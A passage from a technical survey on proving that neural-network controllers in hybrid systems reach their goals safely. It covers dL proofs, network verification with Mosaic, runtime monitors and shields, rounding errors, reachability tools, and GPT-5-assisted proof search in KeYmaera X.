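with a fixed period of 0.1. The speed v then stays between −10 and −1 throughout each cycle, so the gap shrinks at a rate of at least 1 and reaches 20 within 30 time units. This is also safe, since at a closing speed of 10 full braking needs a gap of only 0.5. But the new condition forbids full braking on the way to the goal. That is acceptable only because the model assumes that the car in front never changes speed. If it could brake suddenly, a safe follower might have to give up its deadline.

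A proof of arrival must also account for the network's training range. Teuber and colleagues check their cruise control networks for gaps up to 100 and values of v between −200 and 200. Their theory allows a test after each plant step that discards every run that leaves the range. This test does not weaken a proof of safety within the range, but it could discard runs that never reach the goal, such as one where the car falls behind until the gap exceeds 100. The existence proof must therefore show that the state stays in the range until it reaches the goal. In the running example, the interval from −2 to 1 serves this purpose.

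The bound above also relies on the state staying in the goal once it enters. With the goal 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1, the state may pass through between two readings, so "if s ≥ 1.8, the state is in the goal" would be false. One can instead add x > 0.1 to the plant's domain constraint and prove that s stays below 1.8. Without this constraint, a solution that lasts until s = 1.8 must then have crossed x = 0.1, perhaps in the middle of a cycle. The network also has to obey the output condition only for 0.1 < x ≤ 1.

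Even adding a clock requires some care. Prebet and Platzer (2026) give the example of inserting `?y = 0; y := 1` into a loop, where nothing else uses the new variable y. The first cycle runs normally, but the second fails the test, so the loop cannot complete more than one cycle. Box formulas about the other variables still hold if they held before, but an arrival proof that needs 18 cycles fails. The clock s is harmless because it only counts, and Prebet and Platzer provide an axiom for adding such variables to a differential equation.

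Differential game logic is an alternative to the split. In the game from the section on control loops, Demon chooses the input and the cycle length, and Angel wins if the state reaches the goal. If she wins against every permitted input, she also wins against the network's. A single formula then covers both the bound and the existence of the plant's solution. One still has to prove that the network always returns an output. Otherwise Demon could lose because he has no legal move, and Angel would win without the state reaching the goal. The practical advantage of the split is that it needs only ordinary dL formulas about programs and the check that VerSAILLE already performs.

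### Controllers written in another language

So far we have treated the network as a mathematical function on real numbers. On a real machine it is software with limited precision and memory, and it may raise exceptions. dL cannot describe these features. Heterogeneous dynamic logic (HDL) lets one formula refer to programs from two languages, each with its own logic and prover. Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues compare this to solvers that combine separate theories, such as those of integers and arrays. HDL requires only a few general properties of each logic, and adds choices, tests and loops that can mix programs from both languages.

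The HDL case study is a car approaching a stop sign. A Java method reads the distance and speed as integers and chooses an acceleration, and a hybrid program describes the car's motion. The two parts have separate variables, connected by special formulas. For example, one formula equates a Java integer with the distance in hundredths, rounded to the nearest whole number. The prover KeY verifies the Java method, taking integer overflow into account, and KeYmaera X verifies the motion. HDL's rules then combine the two results into a proof that the car never passes the sign, for any number of control cycles.

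HDL does cover diamond formulas. It defines ⟨α⟩P as ¬[α]¬P, as dL does, and has a variant rule for loops. That rule counts loop iterations, so at least one of the two logics must express natural numbers and the step from one to the next. The combined logic inherits this ability from either one. Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues contrast HDL with methods that describe each component only by a contract. Contracts usually allow more behavior than the component has, so they suit safety proofs but not liveness proofs.

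The case study proves only safety, and a car that never sets off would satisfy its theorem. Its result about the Java method is a box formula, which would hold even if the method never finished. To prove arrival, one would have to prove a diamond formula about the code, which establishes that it terminates and so that the network always returns an output. The formulas connecting the two languages would also have to be stronger. When a value passes from one language to the other, the program picks an arbitrary number and tests whether it matches. A box formula holds even if no number can pass the test, but to prove a diamond formula, one must show that a matching number exists, for instance that the rounded distance fits into the Java variable.

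Rounding can also keep a controller from reaching the goal. Suppose a controller for the running example receives x rounded to one decimal place and stops pushing as soon as it reads 0.1. It may stop pushing at x = 0.14, outside the goal, and the plant's own growth then carries the state away again. An output condition for such a controller must hold for every real state that produces a given reading.

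Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle to verify that HDL's proof rules are sound. They do not yet have a practical tool for complete HDL proofs, and they consider proofs as large as the one in their case study too large to manage with pen and paper alone.

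## Checking the network: on its weights beforehand, or on its outputs as it runs

A proof about a control envelope applies to a network only if the network's outputs satisfy the output condition. A program can check this in advance for every relevant state if the network's weights are available. If only the outputs are visible, a monitor can check each one as the network produces it and substitute a fallback action for any that violates the condition.

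### Turning the condition into linear queries

Existing network verifiers, such as nnenum and Marabou, require the user to describe both the region of inputs and the forbidden outputs with linear inequalities. Output conditions from dL rarely have this form. The one for cruise control in the previous section contains the square (v + Ta⁺)² and joins several cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, an algorithm that breaks such a condition into problems these verifiers can handle. It works for networks made of linear pieces, which includes all ReLU networks.

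The running example x' = x² + u is small enough to follow the steps by hand. Suppose the output condition is

u⁺ ≤ −x² − 0.5 whenever 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

An output that satisfies this makes the state fall at a rate of at least 0.5 until the end of the cycle or until it reaches the goal x ≤ 0.1, because x² only shrinks as x falls. Let the network be the single neuron

g(x) = −0.8 − 1.5 · max(0, x − 0.5).

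1. **Approximate.** Between 0.1 and 1, x² lies on or below the straight line 1.1x − 0.1. Any output with u⁺ ≤ −1.1x − 0.4 therefore satisfies the condition, and this stricter inequality is linear.
2. **Query.** The verifier looks for states where g(x) > −1.1x − 0.4. It finds them between x ≈ 0.36 and x = 0.875.
3. **Filter.** Near each of these states, the network is a linear function, −0.8 below x = 0.5 and −1.5x − 0.05 above it. Substituting these two expressions into the original condition leaves inequalities in x alone. Both hold on the whole suspicious interval, so every alarm was false and the network passes.

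The filter is computationally practical because its arithmetic involves only the network's inputs, usually a handful, and not its neurons. It also makes the answer exact. Teuber and colleagues proved that Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists, so a cruder approximation causes more alarms to filter and takes longer but does not change the answer.

When a condition has many cases and each combination becomes a separate query, the verifier repeatedly computes the network's outputs for the same inputs. Mosaic instead divides the input space into tiles and combines all the forbidden outputs for each tile into one query. In an example with seven forbidden regions spread over three tiles, it needs three queries instead of seven. For the aircraft networks described below, it used about 19,000, where naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

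### Which networks have passed

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues used Mosaic on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system has a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has 270 ReLU neurons in six layers of 45. They checked eight networks for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level.

The two networks that take over after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in 0.35 and 0.28 hours respectively. The "do not climb" proof depended on the exact filter, because the linear approximation alone had raised false alarms. The other six networks were unsafe. Listing every region with violations took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and found between 5,259 and 49,428 of them. In one unsafe encounter, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses the advice, and a near-collision follows six seconds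 later. The two successful proofs do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found violations for both networks when the other aircraft climbs or descends.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, proved that the same two aircraft networks and a cruise control network with 256 ReLU neurons remain safe under bounded rounding errors. The slides for another 2025 study, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, report that a complete analysis of a highway driving network with 512 neurons took 3.6 hours and found it unsafe. The largest network proved safe in these studies still has 270 neurons. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the running time.

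### Adding progress to the output condition

All of these checks concerned safety. Mosaic would work just as well for progress, since the condition in the one-neuron example above already requires it. That check, together with a fixed period of 0.1 and the previous section's existence argument, proves that the neuron brings x from 1 to the goal within 18 cycles. The neuron's outputs range from −0.8 to −1.55, so it would have failed the earlier condition −3 ≤ u⁺ ≤ −1.5 in most states. A state-dependent limit allows gentler controllers with the same deadline.

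A progress condition has to hold only outside the goal and inside the staging set. The invariant from a safety proof is usually too large to serve as the staging set, because it includes states in which the controller has to brake and cannot make progress. The arithmetic may become easier. In the cruise control example, the condition for closing the gap, −10 ≤ v + 0.1a⁺ ≤ −1, is linear, so an ordinary network verifier can check it without Mosaic.

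A failed check is harder to interpret. Suppose a controller for the running example coasts with u = 0 when it reads x between 0.40 and 0.41 and otherwise pushes with u = −2. It violates any condition that requires progress in every cycle. But after one cycle of coasting, the state is above 0.41, and the next push takes it down to about 0.24, past the interval. The controller always reaches the goal, and the check fails only because it covers one cycle at a time. Mosaic's filter cannot remove this false alarm, since the output condition is false on that interval. The user would have to find a different variant or measure progress over two cycles.

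### Monitors with a fallback

In every cycle, a monitor evaluates the output condition for the current state and the proposed output. This takes a few additions, multiplications and comparisons, and no access to the weights. If the condition holds, the monitor passes the output to the plant; otherwise it substitutes a fallback action. If the fallback also satisfies the condition, the network, monitor and fallback together refine the envelope, whatever the network outputs.

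Every box formula about the envelope therefore carries over, including the bounds used for arrival. In the running example, suppose the monitor accepts outputs between −3 and −1.5 and replaces any others with u = −2. With a fixed period of 0.1, the state then reaches the goal within 18 cycles under any network, even an untrained one. A timer can extend this result to a network that crashes or takes too long by applying the fallback. The solution must still exist throughout each cycle, and the cycles must have a minimum length, but these are properties of the plant and the hardware.

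A monitor can enforce both safety and reaching the goal if its condition requires progress and its fallback makes progress. Most monitors in published case studies check only safety.

### A neural controller for waypoints

Kopylov and colleagues built their monitor for a neural network that drives an off-road vehicle, a Polaris MRZR operated by a US Army research center. The vehicle has to reach a waypoint with a given heading and without exceeding a speed limit. They describe the vehicle's state by its speed v and two points, l and r, which lie to its left and right at a distance R, the minimum turning radius. The vehicle has reached the waypoint when both points are within 2ε of where they would be for a perfect arrival. With the usual coordinates, the formulas were so large that simplifying them took hours. Even with the new coordinates, the proof took several person-months.

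KeYmaera X checked two theorems about a safe region of states and a condition on control actions:

- **Theorem 1.** If the state is in the safe region and the action satisfies the condition for a duration δ, the state stays in the safe region for that duration.
- **Theorem 2.** In every safe state, either the vehicle has reached the waypoint, or there are a steering curvature κ and a time limit D > 0 such that κ satisfies the condition for every duration up to D.

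The network has three hidden layers with 96, 32 and 16 neurons. Its training reward was higher the closer l and r were to their target points. In a simulator with a simple vehicle model, it reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints.

Kopylov and colleagues derive Corollary 1 from the two theorems. It states that safe actions can keep the vehicle in the safe region "until we reach the desired waypoint". The theorems prove only that the vehicle never runs out of safe actions before it arrives, although in everyday English the corollary's wording suggests that it will arrive. There are at least three ways it might not.

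- **Standing still.** The rates of change of l and r are all multiples of v. A parked vehicle stays in the same safe state forever. Theorem 2 selects a curvature but does not require any speed.
- **Shrinking time limits.** D may be different in each state, and the theorem gives no smallest value. The model therefore allows Zeno behavior, since it assumes that the controller can react at any moment.
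- **Driving sideways.** Suppose the vehicle should arrive heading north. It is at least 3R south of the waypoint and drives due west. Both l and r then stay at least 2R south of the waypoint, and there the definition of the safe region puts no limit on how far west they may go. The vehicle remains safe at any speed while it drives away from its target.

Because of the sideways route, even a minimum speed and a minimum cycle length would not guarantee that the vehicle arrives. A proof would also need a variant, such as the length of the remaining path. The distance used in training would not work as the variant, because it can grow while the vehicle turns around. The two theorems alone do not prove the claim in the paper's abstract that the vehicle can be controlled to reach every feasible waypoint, though the claim may well be true.

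The monitor never ran on the real vehicle. The first network had learned in a simulator where the controls responded faster and more accurately than on the MRZR, so the researchers trained another with a more detailed vehicle model. Army evaluators reported that the new network followed the planned path more closely than the existing controller and got stuck less often, though it sometimes accelerated too hard. The dL model still assumed that steering changes instantly, so the monitor derived from it worked in the simple simulator but did not match the vehicle.

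Ishii's check of the Autoware driving software also raises the question of whether the car arrives. Ishii cut recorded simulation runs into windows, each following the car toward one target waypoint. With tolerances of 0.2 meters and 0.8 meters per second, the car satisfied all the model's conditions and reached its target in 83.9% of the windows in a simple simulator, and in 77.3% in a more realistic one. There was no window, at any tolerance, in which the car satisfied the conditions but missed its target. But a car stopped far from its target also satisfies the conditions, because it has enough room to accelerate. Ishii excluded windows that did not cover the whole way to the target, so a car that stopped short would probably not have counted as a miss. The result is therefore good evidence that the car reaches its waypoints if it keeps moving, but weaker evidence that it will keep moving.

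### When the fallback causes the stall

Many safe fallbacks bring the system to rest. In the train model of *CESAR* (2023), a method for computing control envelopes automatically, braking is always safe, while accelerating is safe only if the end of the track is far enough away. If the network brakes in every cycle, a safety monitor will not intervene.

The controller can also fail to reach its goal because the monitor rejects the network's choice to move. Suppose a car should come within 1 meter of a stop line without crossing it. Once per second, a network chooses between accelerating at 2 m/s², coasting, and braking at 4 m/s². The car is at rest 1.2 meters from the line. Accelerating for one second would take it 1 meter forward, and stopping from 2 m/s would take another 0.5 meters, so the monitor rejects this action. Coasting and braking leave the car where it is. Even if the network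 chooses to accelerate every second, the car will never move.

*Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) deals with this conflict by requiring a single strategy for both safety and arrival. For a car driving along a line toward a goal, the proof gives an upper speed limit at each position for safety and a lower one for arrival. The model also requires each control cycle to last at least half the maximum duration, which rules out Zeno behavior.

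A monitor can enforce limits of this kind. Outside the goal, it has to check that each output is safe and lowers some variant by a fixed amount per cycle, and the fallback has to pass the same test. The designer can use real arithmetic to determine, before the system runs, whether every state has a suitable fallback. For the car at the stop line, in some states, none of the three given actions is a suitable fallback. A gentler acceleration of 0.5 m/s² would solve the problem. It takes the car to 0.95 meters from the line within one second, and the car can then stop in about 3 centimeters.

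Demanding progress in every cycle can be stricter than necessary. A safety monitor lets the network act freely while there is still room to brake, and an arrival monitor can similarly let it act freely while the fallback can still reach the goal before the deadline. In the running example with cycles of 0.1, the fallback u = −3 brings any state between 0.1 and 1 to the goal within five cycles. For a deadline of 50 cycles, the monitor can therefore accept every output between −3 and −1 for the first 45 cycles and then switch to the fallback. If the network outputs −1 at x = 1, the state does not move during those 45 cycles, but the fallback still brings it to the goal before the deadline.

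This only works if the fallback can always make progress. If another car can block the road indefinitely, no monitor can guarantee arrival, so the proof needs an assumption about the other driver.

### One model, three checks: the highway study

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, is the most complete comparison of these methods so far. A network drives a car along a single lane by choosing to brake, idle or accelerate. A second car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking force may vary. When the controlled car is behind, the condition requires that it could stop without a collision if both cars braked, even if it braked at its weakest and the other car at its strongest. The theorem rules out collisions for unlimited time. It could not also guarantee that the car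 reaches its destination, since the car in front may stop permanently.

The paper uses the resulting output condition to verify the network in advance, to monitor it, and to shield it. The monitor is a Python version of VeriPhy, which replaces a forbidden action with a fallback, here braking. The shield is justified speculative control, which removes the forbidden actions and takes the one the network ranks highest among the rest. The paper reports 1,000 simulations for each setting, all starting from states in which a crash was avoidable.

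| Behavior of the car in front | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | reward 17.63, no crashes | reward 16.72, no crashes | reward 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency braking | reward 5.44, crashes in 99.6% of runs | reward 16.47, no crashes | reward 16.47, no crashes |

Verification found 14,917 regions where the unprotected network violates the condition, despite its good results in the default row. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes with the default behavior and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented all of them. The default row also shows that a fallback can lower the reward, because the monitor brakes whenever it rejects an action, even if idling would have been safe. The shield can choose to idle and did so in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored controller never idled. This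 is a reason to prefer a shield for a system that is supposed to reach a goal.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made the other cars brake hard more often during training. The network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with a braking car in front. Verification still found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations from these regions produced thousands of crashes.

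The study also uncovered several differences between the simulator and the written specification that the dL model follows:

- In the simulator's original setup, the "brake" action lowered a target speed instead of slowing the car. At 10 m/s with a target of 20, "braking" set the target to 15, and the car accelerated.
- The simulated drivers followed a model designed for studying traffic jams. They hardly ever braked hard, so the network did not learn to expect it.
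- The simulator seemed to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted states.
- In 221 of the crashes with the smaller network, the car would have crashed even if it had performed an emergency brake, which the dL theorem rules out. The cause was the simulator's method of moving the cars in short straight steps. With finer steps, these "Euler crashes" disappeared.

A monitor that checks only the controller's outputs cannot detect such differences. A monitor can also check the plant, by testing whether each new reading is consistent with the model's differential equation. In the highway simulator, this test would have failed so often that the shield would have been inactive in most states, so it was reduced to checking whether the state was still in the invariant.

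The reduced check isn't enough to establish arrival, because the deadline depends on how far the plant moves in each cycle. In the running example with outputs between −3 and −1.5, x should fall by at least 0.05 per cycle until it reaches the goal. If the measured fall is only 0.02, the model is wrong and the deadline no longer holds, even though the state is in the invariant and every output was permitted. A monitor can detect this by comparing successive readings, but it can restore the deadline only if the fallback is strong enough to make up for the lost time.

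### Rounding errors

*Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out that safety checks for neural controllers assume exact real numbers, but embedded systems often use fixed-point arithmetic, which has a limited number of digits.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert show that a tiny error can break a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. A robot at distance p from a wall chooses a forward speed v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, where T is the longest possible cycle. In exact arithmetic, it never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only permitted speed is zero, and any positive error drives the robot into the wall. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can add up over many cycles. Letting the robot also move backward solves the problem, because it can then correct an error in the next cycle.

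They express this as a game in which one player chooses the control action and the other adds an error up to a given size. An envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. The test for a network is stricter, because the network's own output has to be safe for every possible error. Existing network verifiers can check this, since the error only adds one more bounded variable. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe robustness as a kind of liveness, but they mean that the controller always has a safe action left, which a robot can satisfy by staying parked forever.

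The cruise control envelope from 2024 was not robust. It permits states in which only full braking prevents a crash, and a rounding error could make the braking slightly weaker. After revising the envelope, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert proved the network with 256 neurons safe for output errors of up to 1.0. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. They then generated fixed-point code whose error stays within 1.0.

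Networks that choose among a few actions need a different analysis, because a tiny error can change which action scores highest. This analysis checks whether both actions are permitted wherever the choice might flip. The two aircraft networks also passed this test. To meet the error bound with one uniform number format, they would need 42 bits per number.

Rounding can also affect the envelope before any network is involved. Some tools compute envelopes numerically, and *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) observes that their rounding errors can invalidate the result. It describes how to fix this by treating the computed envelope as a proposal and proving it again in dL with KeYmaera X.

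Arrival proofs based on a minimum rate tolerate small errors in the controller's output. If the running example's controller should output at most −1.5 but may be off by δ, the guaranteed rate drops from 0.5 to 0.5 − δ. The system still arrives if δ is less than 0.5, but later. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) reports worst-case rounding errors for a conventional cruise controller of 0.146 with 16-bit numbers and 0.0000174 with 32-bit numbers. In the running example, the 16-bit error would extend the deadline from 1.8 to about 2.5 time units, and the 32-bit error would make no noticeable difference.

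Precise goals are more sensitive to speed errors. Suppose the robot in front of the wall has cycles of exactly one second and a speed error of up to 0.25 m/s, and must get as close to the wall as possible. To be sure of avoiding the wall, it has to aim for a point 0.25 meters away, and it may end up anywhere between 0 and 0.5 meters from the wall. If the goal region is narrower than this 0.5-meter range, the robot can miss it in every cycle.

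Safety margins can also cause a stall. *HELIX* (2026) describes a verified compiler and applies it to code that decides whether a robot is too close to an obstacle. To account for rounding, the code treats the robot as too close if the distance is within a margin of the limit. A margin of about 10⁻¹² is enough, but the safety proof would also hold with a much larger one, which could result in an "unmoving, constantly trivially safe robot".

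## Finding the proof automatically, and which true statements have one

In every arrival proof so far, a person chose the variant, the staging set and the output condition. Choosing them takes minutes for a plant with one variable, but for a quadrotor with twelve it may take weeks or fail. Several research groups have therefore tried to automate the search.

One approach needs no variant. A program starts with the set of all permitted initial states. For each control cycle in turn, it computes a region that contains every state the system can then be in. If the region ends up inside the goal, every run has reached the goal.

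### Enclosing all reachable states

In a sampled loop, each cycle requires two calculations. A network verifier first bounds the network's outputs over the current region. A second program then encloses all solutions that start in that region and have an input within those bounds, up to the next reading.

An example is the plant x' = x² + u with the biased neuron g(x) = −3/2 − ½ · max(0, x), a cycle of 0.1 time units and starting states between 0.9 and 1. In the first cycle, the neuron's outputs lie between −2 and −1.95. The lowest possible state at the next reading comes from x = 0.9 with u = −2, and the highest from x = 1 with u = −1.95, so the new region runs from 0.770 to 0.895. After seven cycles, the region's upper end is 0.066, which proves that the system has reached the goal x ≤ 0.1 from every starting state.

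The region is larger than necessary because the calculation treats the state and the output as unrelated. For example, it combines x = 1 with an output of −1.95, which the neuron produces at x = 0.9. The next cycle then starts from a region that includes the results of such impossible combinations. After six cycles the region is 0.25 wide, although the actual states spread over only 0.14. A program can avoid much of this excess width by writing the output as a linear function of the state plus a small error, and by carrying that function from cycle to cycle.

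To enclose the solutions between two readings, many tools guess an enclosure and then check it. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through an example that happens to be the running plant with u = 0. The equation is x' = x², the start z lies between 1 and 1.25, and the step lasts 1/8 of a time unit. The guess is that x(t) stays within 1/8 of the polynomial z + z²t. The solution must satisfy

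x(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds.

Substituting any function from the guessed band into the right-hand side gives a function whose difference from z + z²t lies between −3/64 and 21/256. Both bounds are within ±1/8, so the integral maps the band into itself, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the solution lies in the band. If the check fails, the program widens the band or shortens the step. A polynomial paired with an error interval is called a Taylor model.

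### What the tools can handle

Shen and Chou's program, DiffReach, performs both calculations in continuous time on a graphics processor and keeps the linear connection between the state and the network's output. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, it computed enclosures for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each in about 0.2 seconds. The enclosures of the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. These figures don't measure whether the quadrotors reach a goal.

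The enclosures get worse over longer horizons. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a quadrotor with a neural controller to five times its usual length, 42% of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting the starting range of the roll, pitch and yaw angles lowered this share to 24%. An infinite enclosure gives no information about the quadrotor's state, so it cannot prove that the quadrotor arrives, or even that the solution still exists. It also does not show that the quadrotor diverges.

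*Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, which works only in discrete steps. It replaces the differential equation with Euler's method, which computes the next state as the current state plus the rate of change times the step length. The plant and the network, repeated for every step, then form one large computation that a network verifier can bound as a whole. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either the range of a state variable at some step or a neuron into its cases. To prove arrival, it looks for a step at which the bounds on the state lie entirely inside the goal.

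The test suite has twelve reach-avoid tasks from a 2025 competition, four of which turned out to have false specifications. The table lists the computing times in seconds for the other eight, alongside CORA's times. CORA is an established tool that uses more flexible shapes than boxes.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
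| Oscillating platform (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

None of the four other tools in the comparison solved the last two tasks either. CLIPPER is slow on the unicycle and navigation tasks, probably because it describes every enclosure as a box with sides parallel to the axes. When a vehicle changes its heading, its set of possible states rotates too. The smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, and the next step treats the empty corners as possible states.

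A proof about a discrete-step model does not show whether the continuous plant blows up. With u = 0 and a start at x = 1, the continuous plant blows up at t = 1, but Euler's method with a step of 0.1 gives 1.1, then 1.221, and a finite number at every later step.

Requiring the whole enclosure to be in the goal at the same moment can also be too strict. Suppose the goal is 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1. The states that started between 0.9 and 1 are spread over 0.14 by the time they reach the goal, so they never all fit in it at once, although each passes through it. The program has to split the starting range into narrower pieces and handle each separately.

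*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) proposes to shorten the forward computation by also working backward from the goal. The backward step finds states that are certain to enter the goal within a given number of steps. In the running example, every reading between 0.1 and 0.25 leads to a state below 0.1 one cycle later. The forward enclosure after six cycles runs from −0.04 to 0.21, so the computation can stop there. Finding such backward sets for a real network is hard. One of the paper's methods starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it around its center until its forward enclosure fits into the target. The proposal covers discrete time and has no published measurements yet.

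### Learned measures of progress

A reachable-set computation has to follow the system all the way to the goal, while a proof with a variant requires an inequality to hold in each state, however long the journey takes. But someone has to find the variant, and the distance to the goal often does not work, as with the off-road vehicle in the previous section. A program can instead learn a variant from data, often as a second neural network.

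A small example shows what the training has to discover. A cart has position x and speed v, with x' = v and v' = u, and a network has learned to output roughly −x − v. The obvious measure of distance from rest at the origin is x² + v². If the output is exactly −x − v, its Lie derivative is −2v², which is zero whenever the cart stands still for an instant, so this measure has no minimum rate of progress. Adding the product of x and v solves the problem. For

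V = x² + xv + v²,

the Lie derivative is exactly −V.

Suppose a network verifier has shown that the output differs from −x − v by at most 0.02 wherever V ≤ 1. The error adds at most 0.04 · √V to the Lie derivative of V, so V falls at a rate of at least 0.006 between V = 1 and V = 0.01. Therefore −V is a differential variant, and because V cannot rise in this range, the region V ≤ 1 serves as the bounded staging set. From V = 1, the cart reaches V ≤ 0.01 within 165 time units. A sharper calculation, which uses the fact that V falls faster when it is larger, lowers this bound to about 5.5. The proof works for any such network under continuous feedback, as long as the solution is unique. It uses only the inequality, so it does not matter how V was found.

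Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train controllers and certificates together for groups of robots and for vehicles driving in a platoon. Each agent i has a function Vᵢ, which is zero only at its target, and a barrier function hᵢ, which has to stay nonnegative to keep the agent safe. Agents influence one another, so each Vᵢ may grow when a neighbor is far from its own target. For two agents, the inequalities could be

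V₁' ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and V₂' ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Adding them gives (V₁ + V₂)' ≤ −(V₁ + V₂), so the sum shrinks exponentially even though one of them may rise for a while. If the sum starts at 1, it falls below 0.05 within 3 time units. It may never reach zero, so Zhou and colleagues define each goal as an open region around the target. If a neighbor moves out of communication range, its term drops out of the inequality. That term was never negative, so the remaining inequality is stricter and the argument still holds.

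Training starts with a controller already trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional controller. A verifier then searches for states that violate the inequalities, training continues on these counterexamples, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no more. To avoid repeating this process for every team size, Zhou and colleagues transfer certificates from a small system to larger ones built from the same kinds of parts. The inequalities refer to the trained controller itself, so the guarantee does not depend on a favorable choice of input. However, the verification takes place outside dL, and a dL proof would also need the learned functions to be smooth.

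### From a computed enclosure to a dL proof

Reachability tools are large programs, optimized for speed, that compute with rounded numbers. Qian and Platzer leave the tools' code unchanged and check its output. Their checker reads the enclosures a tool has computed and proves each step in dL.

dL has no fixed-point theorem for the self-mapping band, but a simple rule takes its place. To prove that e > 0 holds along a solution, it is enough that e > 0 holds at the start and that e > 0 can be proved under the assumption e ≥ 0. In the example above, we may therefore assume that the solution is still within 1/8 of z + z²t, the edge included. This limits its rate of change, and integrating the limits shows that it is strictly inside the band. The solution can therefore never get to the edge. Qian and Platzer prove that every enclosure that passes the band check with a small margin to spare has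 a dL proof of this kind.

Qian and Platzer tested the checker on polynomial systems with two to seven variables and no controllers. These included the Van der Pol oscillator and the Robertson equations, which describe a chemical reaction. Three tools supplied 17 sets of enclosures. A version of the checker in the theorem prover Lean proved all eight sets from Ariadne. The proofs took between 16 seconds for 372 steps and 31 minutes for 134,888 steps. The checker rejected all nine sets from Flow* and JuliaReach because at least one step in each failed the band check. A failed check does not prove that an enclosure is wrong, but these failures led Qian and Platzer to errors in both programs, and they constructed other problems on which the computed enclosures miss the solution.

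KeYmaera X was much slower than the Lean version. It checked only the first ten steps of the Robertson examples, in about eight minutes each, and in most other cases did not finish a single step in reasonable time. The Lean version is faster because it runs a compiled program and Lean accepts the result without rebuilding the whole proof, so users also have to trust Lean's compiler.

All these proofs concern safety, but extending them to arrival would take little extra logic. If the enclosure at time T lies inside the goal, the box formula "if t = T, the state is in the goal" follows. Because the enclosures are bounded, the solution lasts until T by BEx, and combining this with the box formula gives the diamond formula. For a sampled network, each cycle would need its own enclosure, computed with the network's output as a constant input, and a separate check of the bounds on that output.

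The pipeline in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* uses enclosures of a single cycle to prove safety for unlimited time. It uses a set E of state-input pairs. From every pair in E, the plant must stay safe until the next reading, when some new input must form a pair in E with the new state. By induction, the system then stays safe for any number of cycles.

The sets are zonotopes, which are cubes stretched, tilted or projected by a linear map. When the formulas are large, KeYmaera X's general arithmetic is too slow to prove that one zonotope lies inside another. A fast numerical program therefore computes a candidate matrix that expresses one zonotope in terms of the other, and the prover only multiplies matrices and compares numbers, with a small tolerance for rounding.

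The two examples are a point mass, which must keep its position and speed within limits, and a jet engine model with two state variables. Both have a sampling period of 0.1. The researchers checked the containment by inspecting plots, although their theorem would support a formal proof. The Taylor models they give also omit the disturbances that the envelopes are supposed to withstand. A network could use the resulting envelopes like any other safety envelope, but these envelopes do not require progress.

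### Language models that write proofs

Enclosures work best for fixed numbers and short horizons. A proof with symbolic parameters, such as an arbitrary train weight, still requires choosing invariants and proof rules. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose them.

The model first describes the problem in words, including which player controls what, and then writes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails, and the model summarizes the findings before trying again. The prover's kernel checks every step, so a bad idea can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted.

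The model found proofs for all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove with its built-in automation. When it received a full list of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it solved only two. Each problem had a limit of eight runs and 24 dollars.

The four safety problems concern a train with air brakes, the temperature of a chemical reaction, an oscillator, and populations of predators and prey. For the populations, the model found that the forest department can add just enough animals to bring both species to an equilibrium, where they stay indefinitely, and it wrote a 49-line script based on this idea.

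The fifth problem is the closest to proving arrival. A cooling system in a nuclear power plant has to absorb a required amount of heat by a deadline without discharging too much coolant. A human expert needed three days for the proof. Two batches of four parallel model runs took 47 and 40 minutes and together cost less than 13 dollars. The formula to be proved is that once the deadline has passed, the system has absorbed enough heat. Like the bounds used earlier to split arrival into two parts, it does not guarantee that the clock reaches the deadline.

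Kabra and colleagues also had the model construct control envelopes, and it succeeded on four of the five problems. The cooling system was apparently the exception, since its runs used up the budget. None of the case studies contains a neural controller.

### True statements that must have a proof

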